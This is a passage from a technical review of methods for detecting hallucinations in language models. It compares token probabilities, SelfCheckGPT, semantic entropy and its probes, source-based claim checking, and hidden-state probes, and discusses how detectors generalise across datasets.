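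Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found at least some false information in 73 per cent of them. The researchers scored each detector by the area under its curve of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are false) against recall (the share of false sentences that are flagged). Unlike the AUROC, this area depends on how common false sentences are, so random guessing would score 0.73. Rating each sentence by its average token score gave 0.83, and rating it by its maximum token score gave 0.88.

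The probabilities have to come from the model that wrote the text. When Manakul and colleagues used probabilities from LLaMA-30B in place of GPT-3's, the average token score dropped to 0.75, hardly better than guessing, although the entropy scores did better at 0.81.

Token scores are a flawed measure of doubt about a fact because a low probability may only reflect a choice of wording. A model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and these phrasings split the probability even if the model never names another city. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a detector based on token uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58.

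The signal is also brief. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked token entropy through long answers by Qwen3 models. Entropy rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one token. After an invented name, the grammar and context make the next words easy to predict. Averaging entropy over the whole answer can therefore hide the one point where the model's uncertainty was visible.

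### Agreement between samples

Manakul and colleagues propose SelfCheckGPT, a detector that needs only the model's text output. It takes one main answer and samples 20 more from the same model, at a setting that lets the model choose less probable tokens more often. The samples should repeat facts the model has learned and differ on details it has invented.

In the most accurate version, another language model compares each sentence of the main answer with each sample and answers yes or no to whether the sample supports it. The score of a sentence is

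$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_n,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $x_n$ is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply. If 14 of 20 samples support a birth year, the sentence scores 0.3. If only two do, it scores 0.9.

Some versions need less computation because they replace the yes-or-no question. One uses a small classifier trained to recognise whether one text contradicts another. Another counts words and gives a sentence a high score if it contains a word that is rare in the samples. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve on the GPT-3 passages. The last column covers the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in passages that are not entirely invented.

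| Detector | Any false sentence | Wholly false sentences, harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Average token score | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Maximum token score | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no question | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because guessing already scores 0.73. The harder task is probably closer to ordinary use, where an answer mixes true and false sentences, and even the best version fell well short of a perfect score on it.

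To check one passage, the most accurate version needs 20 extra passages and about 160 yes-or-no questions, since passages had eight sentences on average. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra passages. With four instead of 20, the correlation between the detector's passage scores and the annotators' passage scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

SelfCheckGPT did less well in Zhu and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.67. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may repeat it in every sample.

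Newer models may make this problem more common. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models' safety, found that the leading systems scored high on a SelfCheckGPT consistency test but lower on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual accuracy. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that hardly vary in meaning even when the models are uncertain, which leaves a detector little disagreement to measure.

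### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement among a model's answers with a single number and remove the effect of wording. Their detector samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?" In the main tests, the detector used GPT-3.5 to check entailment.

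If $P(c)$ is the probability that an answer has meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}P(c)\ln P(c).$$

One can estimate $P(c)$ from token probabilities by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group and rescaling so that the group probabilities sum to one. If token probabilities are unavailable, one can use the share of samples in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that using these shares worked about as well, so the method can run on a closed model.

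Suppose that six of ten answers date a treaty to 1848, three to 1849 and one to 1851. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90$$

nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.39 here. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0.

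Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and simple mathematics, with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.69, so much of the benefit came from ignoring differences in wording. A classifier trained on the model's final hidden state also reached 0.69, although it had labelled answers to learn from. P(True), in which the model is shown its own sampled answers and the score is the probability that it then labels the main answer true, reached 0.70 and seemed to improve with model size.

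Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". A year doesn't entail a particular day, so the detector counted two meanings and raised a false alarm. Whether those answers agree depends on how precise an answer the user needs.

Long answers need an extra step, because two samples of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the detector computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether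 the claim was likely to be true.

### Why stable errors escape

In the treaty example, the semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever date is correct, because the formula does not take into account which answer is true. It gives one score to the question rather than a separate score to each answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers vary, which is useful only because some kinds of error make them vary more.

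Repeated sampling can expose invented answers because they often vary between samples. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked for Kalai's birthday three times, a semantic entropy of $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. Even if a model has only two equally likely dates to choose from, ten samples will all agree in only one case in 512 ($2\times 0.5^{10}$).

Semantic entropy can miss a misconception learned from the training data, because the model repeats it consistently. If a model gives the same false answer 95 per cent of the time, ten samples will all repeat it in about 60 per cent of cases ($0.95^{10}$), and the semantic entropy will then be 0. A correct answer that the model has learned well also gets 0, so no threshold can separate the two. More samples wouldn't help. With a single alternative answer for the other 5 per cent, the estimate would settle at about 0.2 nats, which is still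 low. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, and say that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

How often this matters depends on the model and the questions. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Its figures imply that Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 44 per cent of such questions in Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and on 25 per cent in TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the shares were 23 and 14 per cent. Semantic entropy gives all these questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

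Ma and colleagues try to separate these cases with logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. The conversion discards the overall level of the scores. Logits of 2 and 1 give two tokens the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11, but the higher level may indicate that the model has had more relevant training. Their measure averages the negative logits of the chosen tokens over the answers in a group. Its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67 where all samples agreed, and across all questions it was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. The measure recovers part of the missing information, but it requires logits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training does not strictly tie the size of a logit to confidence.

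In long answers, a model's earlier errors can also make repeated samples agree. If a biography names the wrong home town, every new sample of the next sentence builds on that error, and the samples may well agree on a school there. In answers by four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. These later claims made up 10,900 of the 13,758 unsupported claims.

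This effect could grow with model size. Chakrabarti estimates that about 11 per cent of claims at the start of Qwen3-32B's long answers were unsupported, and that the rate was about two and a half times as high at the end. However, the comparison of entropies covers only unsupported claims. If true claims late in an answer also have lower entropy, a detector could still rank them correctly against unsupported ones. A fairer test would report the AUROC separately for early and late claims.

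### Semantic entropy probes

Measuring semantic entropy makes a query take five to ten times as much computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by predicting semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, which requires access to the model's internals.

For each training question, they store one hidden state, taken either just before the model starts to answer or at the end of the answer. They then sample ten more answers, compute their semantic entropy and classify it as high or low, using the cut-off that minimises the variation within the two groups. They fit a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state. This method doesn't require checking whether any answer is true, and once the probe is trained, a new question needs no extra samples.

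The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95. The highest values are partly an artefact of BioASQ, a dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These questions tend to have low entropy because few meanings are possible, so a probe can do well by recognising the form of the question. In a more convincing experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

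The probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On a dataset left out of training, their AUROC was higher than that of the correctness-trained probes by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. They were still less accurate than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. *SEReDeEP* (2025) reports a loss of about 10 per cent of precision, but this figure is second-hand. The probes also share a weakness with semantic entropy, because a question that the model always answers with the same misconception counts as low entropy in training.

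### Asking the question differently

Repeated sampling keeps the question fixed and varies only the random choice of tokens. A detector can also rephrase the question, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from errors that recur under every phrasing. It calls the recurring errors "confabulation", which is almost the reverse of how Farquhar and colleagues use the term. If rephrasing brings out the correct answer, the model could produce it without new information.

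Paraphrases can therefore expose some errors that repetition misses. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, so its semantic entropy is 0. The detector then rewrites the question in five ways and runs each version through the model twice. If two of the versions produce the same new answer both times, the ten answers split six to four and the entropy rises to 0.67.

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) judges an answer by whether it stays consistent when the detector adds an expression of uncertainty to the prompt. The experiment compares this method with token probabilities, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT on 5,949 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and 3,610 from NQ-Open, which come from Google searches. Both sets test factual answers, so the experiment covers hallucination but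 not deliberately altered inputs.

Disagreement between answers is more direct evidence of a robustness failure than of a false answer. If the criterion is that inputs with the same meaning should get the same answer, two different answers are already a failure, whichever is correct. For example, a model labels the film review negative after an attacker replaces "moving" with "stirring". A detector could rewrite the altered review in nine ways. If the model labels eight of the rewrites positive, its negative label probably depends on the exact wording of the altered review.

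Comparing a model's answers to rephrased versions of an input detects an attack only if the rephrasing preserves the meaning and breaks the attack. A faithful paraphrase of a prompt injection would preserve the planted instruction, so the model might follow it in every version. Unfamiliar inputs can also produce consistent errors. If a model misreads every rephrasing of a review written in Shakespearean style, its answers agree and the detector raises no alarm.

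### Checking claims against sources

Detecting errors that persist when a question is repeated and rephrased requires evidence from outside the model. A typical fact-checking system splits an answer into claims, searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and checks whether the passages support each claim. Splitting the answer makes it easier to catch one false claim in a sentence that contains several. For example, "Born in Leeds in 1931, she studied chemistry" contains three claims.

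Manakul and colleagues tested how much outside evidence adds. They kept SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no question but replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score on the harder task rose from 0.53 to 0.65, and the correlation with the annotators' scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The researchers supplied the right article every time, but a deployed checker would have to find it.

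The judge is often a model trained for the purpose. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that early checkers used general entailment classifiers, which struggled with the variety of errors language models make, and that later ones were trained on examples written by stronger models. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that one of these later checkers, MiniCheck, matched GPT-4 on tests that require checking several facts together and costs less to run.

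Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a version of Llama 3 trained on answers labelled for correctness. It comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) reproduces its instructions. Lynx receives a question, a document and an answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with "PASS" or "FAIL". An answer passes only if it neither contradicts the document nor adds anything to it.

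A claim passes if the retrieved document supports it, whether or not the claim is true. A true claim therefore fails when the search misses the right document, and a false claim can pass when the search returns an outdated one.

Small error rates also add up over a long answer. Suppose the search finds a supporting passage for 90 per cent of true claims, and the judge recognises the support in 90 per cent of those cases. The checker then accepts only 81 per cent of true claims. If the errors are independent, an answer with ten true claims has an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

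*MAM-AI* (2026) evaluates a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that bases its answers on retrieved medical documents. Lynx-70B, acting as the judge, checked all 2,989 answers and caught nearly all the hallucinations. However, its precision was only between 0.36 and 0.57, depending on the system's configuration, so between 43 and 64 of every 100 alarms were false. Many of these false alarms were for incomplete answers or refusals to answer. Such omissions may be serious for a midwife, but they are a different failure from hallucinations such as an invented dose.

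The evaluators therefore added GPT-5 as a second judge. It read every answer that Lynx had failed and classified the problem as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This removes false alarms but cannot catch a hallucination that Lynx passed, because GPT-5 reads only the answers that Lynx failed. The evaluators had also considered gpt-oss-120b but rejected it because, like Lynx, it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations.

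General-purpose models also make mistakes when judging answers, and many tests of detectors rely on them for labels. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models on detecting hallucinations in Chinese and English. On HaluReal, one part of its benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 84 per cent of Chinese cases and 85 per cent of English ones, while GPT-5.4 was right in 63 and 71 per cent. On the part about AI agents, both scored about 72 per cent in English, but in Chinese Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 50.

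Models that hallucinated less in their own writing also tended to locate false passages more accurately, which suggests that judges rely partly on what they learned in training. A judge may therefore miss an error if it learned the same falsehood as the model it is checking. The MAM-AI evaluators tried to reduce this risk by choosing a second judge from a different model family than Lynx or the models that wrote the answers.

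## Whether hidden states reveal more than the output does

Supporters of internal methods claim that hidden states contain signs of error that do not appear in the text. PoLLMgraph outperforms detectors that use only the output, which is consistent with that claim. Sceptics reply that a classifier trained on hidden states mostly picks up information already available from the question, the answer and the token probabilities.

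A language model computes its hidden states from the text with fixed weights, so anyone who has the text and the weights can recompute them. In that sense, the sceptics must be right that hidden states add no information. The practical dispute is whether a detector finds more errors with hidden states than without them, and whether those states have to come from the model that wrote the text.

### Why a high AUROC cannot decide it

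A hidden state reflects the question as well as whatever the model has learned about the answer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that published detectors rely heavily on the question. A detector can use the question's format, because a two-way choice is easier to get right by luck than an open question, or its subject, because a model may be strong in one subject and weak in another. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the share that Llama-3-8B gets right in a domain tends towards 0 or 1.

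Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 science questions correctly but only 30 of 100 history questions. A detector that recognises only the subject would give every history answer a higher alarm score than any science answer. Its AUROC would be 0.81, although it could not tell a right history answer from a wrong one. Seo and colleagues therefore propose estimating how well the question alone predicts errors and subtracting that from the detector's score.

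*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times. On logic puzzles, a probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But on another 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states.

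Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher 74 per cent of the time, so it detected more than question difficulty. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of the signal was in the text.

### The gain over a combined output baseline

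Li and colleagues measure what hidden states add to the other information a detector could use. They first build a detector $S^*$ from many output signals, then add the hidden states $H$. The conditional gain is

$$\Delta_H=\text{AUROC}(S^*+H)-\text{AUROC}(S^*).$$

If hidden states alone score 0.85 but identify the same errors as the output signals, the conditional gain is close to zero.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were tested on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and must recall its identifier in a public catalogue. An answer counts as an error if it contains a nonexistent identifier that was not copied from the prompt. The other task is a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Each model gave more than 8,600 usable answers to the open-ended task and about 1,750 to the multiple-choice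 test.

The baseline combines five blocks of information:

- the identifier or letter the model gave
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers
- the prompt

Li and colleagues fit a logistic regression to each block, then another to combine the five scores, a method called stacking. For the comparison, they add a sixth score from a logistic regression on hidden states taken about 70 per cent of the way through the model's layers. They keep all answers to the same prompt together in either the training or the test data, so the detector cannot benefit from training on another answer to a test prompt.

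| Task | Model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier recall | Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifier recall | Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Multiple choice, full response included | Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

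The 95 per cent confidence interval for every gain in the table lies above zero. The last row gives the fairer figure for Llama because the baseline includes the full response. The original baseline included only the text of the chosen option, but Llama's responses usually also contained a long explanation. Adding the full response improved the baseline and cut the gain by about a third. Qwen's responses were mostly a single letter, so the same change hardly affected its result.

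Hidden states could add little to the baseline on identifier recall. Whether an identifier exists depends only on the identifier itself, and the same identifiers recur across prompts, so a classifier can learn which ones are real. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifier string reached an AUROC of 0.9826. The full baseline reached 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could have improved on it by only 0.0111.

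The gains look more alike when measured as a proportion of the baseline's ranking errors. One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs that a detector puts in the wrong order. Adding hidden states reduced that share by about 14 per cent for both models on identifiers. On multiple choice, the reduction was 16 per cent for Qwen and 17 per cent for Llama with the full response included.

A test that left less room for memorising identifiers also supports the ceiling explanation. Li and colleagues could not separate Qwen's answers into groups with no identifiers in common, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99 per cent of them. Instead, they divided the catalogue into five parts and tested on each in turn, judging only the identifiers in that part. The baseline fell to 0.81 and the gain rose to 0.0285, close to Qwen's gain on multiple choice. This is only a rough check, because it changes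 the task as well as the split.

A weak baseline can make hidden states look far more useful than they are. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and repeated answers from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The baseline's score fell from 0.820 to 0.568, while the score with hidden states fell only from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that compared hidden states only with the wording of the answers could therefore report a gain almost nine times too large.

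*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that simple measures of output confidence detected hallucinations better than activation probes in all six tested models with more than 410 million parameters. The difference was 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B. These figures compare the two signals separately, so adding activations to output confidence could still improve detection. In the identifier task, hidden states alone did worse than the baseline but improved it slightly when added to it.

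It is unclear how well Li and colleagues' results apply to other settings. Both models are small, and the researchers ran them at reduced numerical precision. Cybersecurity identifiers are also an unusual kind of fact, with a fixed format and a complete list of valid values. Because the test checks only whether an identifier exists, a real identifier for the wrong technique counts as correct. Most factual errors in ordinary use are more like this mistake than like an invented identifier.

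The estimated gain may be too high or too low. The baseline counts words and short character strings, which reveals little about whether an explanation makes sense, and it omits semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. A stronger baseline might leave less for hidden states to add. The estimate may be too low because the main analysis uses one layer and a linear classifier, which may miss useful information. Converting each identifier into a separate statement about its existence raised the AUROC of Qwen's hidden states from 0.944 to 0.978, but the conditional gain was still only 0.0043. A network with SAPLMA's architecture did worse than the linear classifier on multiple choice, perhaps because it had few training questions.

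### When another model reads the text

If hidden states help because they contain information about a model's errors that other models lack, another model's hidden states should be a poor substitute. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested this by passing text from one model through a second, the "observer". They trained classifiers on the hidden states to label each token as sound, the start of a hallucination or its continuation.

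They started with answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and measured the detection of starting tokens by the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing would score 0.024. Detection using SmolLM2's own hidden states scored 0.362, and detection using those of Gemma 2, which has about 2 billion parameters, scored 0.471. However, Gemma 2 is the more capable model, so its higher score might come from its broader knowledge.

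Gupta and Buscaldi therefore reversed the arrangement and had SmolLM2 read text by Mistral-7B. Guessing would score 0.005 here.

| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label constraints | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention added | 0.221 | 0.242 |
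| BERT with label constraints | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The label constraints discourage impossible sequences, such as a continuation with no start. The smaller observer did better with all three classifiers that use these constraints and worse with the two that don't.

The differences are too small to show that an observer is better than the writer, though the experiment is better evidence that a small observer can come close. The test text contained only 57 starting tokens, and the researchers ran each classifier with one random seed. Changing the layers also moved one score by more than the 0.021 between the best results for Mistral and its observer. On SmolLM2's own text, the simplest classifier scored 0.330 with layers selected by Zhou and colleagues' cosine-similarity ranking and 0.380 with ten layers picked at random, which raises further doubt about whether AbnorDetector's ranking is useful.

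*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a larger study, supports the use of observers but does not compare them with the model that wrote the response. The researchers trained a linear classifier on an observer's hidden states to decide whether the documents supplied with a response supported it. The test set was 2,700 responses by six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders cannot obtain. Four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters gave AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894. Part of that performance came from distinguishing models that hallucinate often from models that rarely do. When the AUROC was calculated for each of the six models and then averaged, the best observer scored 0.857. Leaving one of the six out of training made little difference, probably no more than about 0.02.

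Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported. Using the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score produced an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below that of the classifier on the same model's hidden states. They used a single untuned prompt, so better prompting might reduce the difference. But hidden states also improved the results of a detector trained specifically to find unsupported passages in text. Averaging its score with the hidden-state classifier's raised the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924.

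This gain of 0.060 is about the same as the largest gain Li and colleagues found over their five-block baseline, although the baseline here is only one text detector. The gain came entirely from models that had not written the responses. Hidden states can therefore be useful because they represent the text in detail, even without information available only to the model that wrote it. This task suits a model that did not write the response, because the evidence is in the supplied documents and checking a response means comparing two texts. The model that wrote the response is more likely to have an advantage when the answer depends on its stored knowledge.

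### Does a model privately know that it is wrong?

Some of the best-known evidence that hidden states encode errors comes from SAPLMA and AbnorDetector, which both learned to detect falsehoods from text that the model had not written. Their results show that hidden states can help to separate true statements from false ones, but not that they contain special information about the model's own mistakes.

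A model with the usual architecture also keeps no separate record of having written something. If it is given its finished answer with the same prompt, it computes essentially the same hidden states as it did while writing. Any information in the hidden states that isn't in the prompt or answer must therefore come from the model's weights, for instance whether it learned a particular fact reliably during training.

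In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict if it will answer correctly better than another model's hidden states do. They trained probes to make this prediction from the question alone, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Over all the questions, a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage. They suspected that agreement between models hid the effect. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted success for the other.

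They then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had a small advantage. After they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the advantage averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA and was statistically significant for all four models. There was no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on what a given model remembers.

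The factual result is the best evidence here for private knowledge, but it is of little use for detection. The published percentages imply that the probes on a model's own states had average AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, close to chance. The selection of questions also puts the other model at a disadvantage, because whenever the two models disagree, any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong answer. This may explain some of the gap.

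Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no sign of privileged access in larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B to predict from the question whether it would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent. When the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. Because the predictors were whole language models rather than probes, they might not have used information that a probe could find, but the result gives no reason to expect large models to judge themselves better.

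Hidden states may also give no sign of an error when a model has learned a falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that they mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. It reports that detectors do significantly worse on hallucinations that draw on learned associations than on others. For example, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may be using a strong association between Sydney and Australia, so its hidden states could look much like those behind a correct answer.

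### What internal methods still offer

Even if most of this is right, there is still a practical case for internal methods. The pass that produces the answer already computes the writer's hidden states. Li and colleagues' output baseline used six answers to each question, but on multiple choice a single hidden state did slightly better for both models. An operator who cannot sample repeatedly might therefore get similar accuracy from one pass. An observer needs a separate pass, but Rathmayr and colleagues measured only 60 to 198 milliseconds per response, depending on the observer's size.

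Hidden states also exist for every token, so a detector can mark where an error begins. Semantic entropy can locate errors only claim by claim, and it needs further questions and samples to do so. Gupta and Buscaldi's best score on Mistral's text, 0.242, is low but nearly fifty times what guessing would achieve.

The case that hidden states reveal more than the output is strongest when the output contains little text. Qwen's multiple-choice answers included no explanation to check, and the chosen letter alone gave an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Token probabilities and repeated answers supplied most of the missing information, but hidden states still added 0.029 to the AUROC.

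### An experiment that would settle the matter

No experiment described here combines a strong output baseline, an observer and the writer's own hidden states. Li and colleagues have no observer, Rathmayr and colleagues have no writer's states, and Ashuach and colleagues use only the question. A decisive test would apply all three to the same answers. If $O$ stands for the observer's hidden states and $W$ for the writer's, the quantity to measure is

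$$\Delta_W=\text{AUROC}(S^*+O+W)-\text{AUROC}(S^*+O).$$

The baseline $S^*$ should include semantic entropy and a language model fine-tuned to judge the text. Since adding any model might help, the experiment should also replace $W$ with the hidden states of a second observer of similar ability. The comparison should include pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, so that difficulty cannot explain the result. It should also separate questions that depend on memory from those that supply a source.

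If the writer's hidden states added more than a second observer's, they would contain information about the writer's errors that other models' states lack. If they added no more, an operator could use an observer without access to the writer. Researchers can already run this test on models with published weights.

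## Whether a detector carries over to new criteria, data and models

Song and colleagues present LUNA as a universal framework. "Universal" could mean that engineers can refit the same procedure for each new criterion, or that a single trained detector covers several criteria, such as false answers and hostile inputs. It could also mean that a trained detector keeps working when the questions, the language or the monitored model changes. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support for the others.

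The experiments with LUNA and AbnorDetector support only the claim about refitting. Song and colleagues built a separate chain for each criterion, and Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of failure. Both teams tested each detector on the criterion it was fitted for. Showing that one trained detector covers several criteria would require, for example, scoring the jailbreak classifier on false answers. As designed, LUNA could hardly pass such a test, because it scores altered inputs and false answers differently.

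An operator can run several detectors side by side, but their false alarms accumulate. Three detectors that each flag 5 per cent of normal cases would together flag about 14 per cent if their errors were independent.

### Error probes on new questions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested how well probes carry over between ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained the probes on the hidden state at the token that gives the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These probes did much better than probes on the last token when tested on the datasets they were trained on. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

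They then trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. They reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, which counts a reversed ranking as a success. A probe that put 70 per cent of pairs in the wrong order would score 0.7, and no probe could score below 0.5. Most scores were above 0.5, which they at first describe as some degree of generalisation, but an operator without labels for the new data would not know whether to reverse the probe's ranking.

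Orgad and colleagues also make a more informative comparison, between their probes and a simple output signal that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. On a new dataset, the probes rarely had a higher AUROC than this signal. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills. For example, probes carried over among three sets of factual questions and among three sets that test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness differently for different skills.

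*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a similar loss within a single field. It trained probes on one of two sets of finance questions, FinQA and TAT-QA, and tested them on the other. The AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 across three newer models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). The transferred probes typically did worse than signals from the model's output, so the study recommends training a new probe for each task.

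Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report larger falls in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They fitted five detectors to Llama-2-7B's hidden states on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. One detector, ReDeEP, compares how much a response draws on the supplied documents with how much it draws on the model's stored knowledge. Another uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state with a few active features out of many.

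| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.514 | 0.281 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 | 0.197 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.216 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 | 0.226 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.196 |

Part of the fall comes from a shortcut in RAGTruth. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of the responses that turn structured data into text, but in only 52 per cent of its answers to questions and 46 per cent of its summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else scored 0.712, nearly as high as ReDeEP. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe on the hidden states identified them perfectly, but this cue is useless on SQuAD. The linear probe scored 0.690 on RAGTruth's question-answering task alone, so a fairer estimate of its fall to chance on SQuAD is about 0.18.

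### One direction for truth, or several

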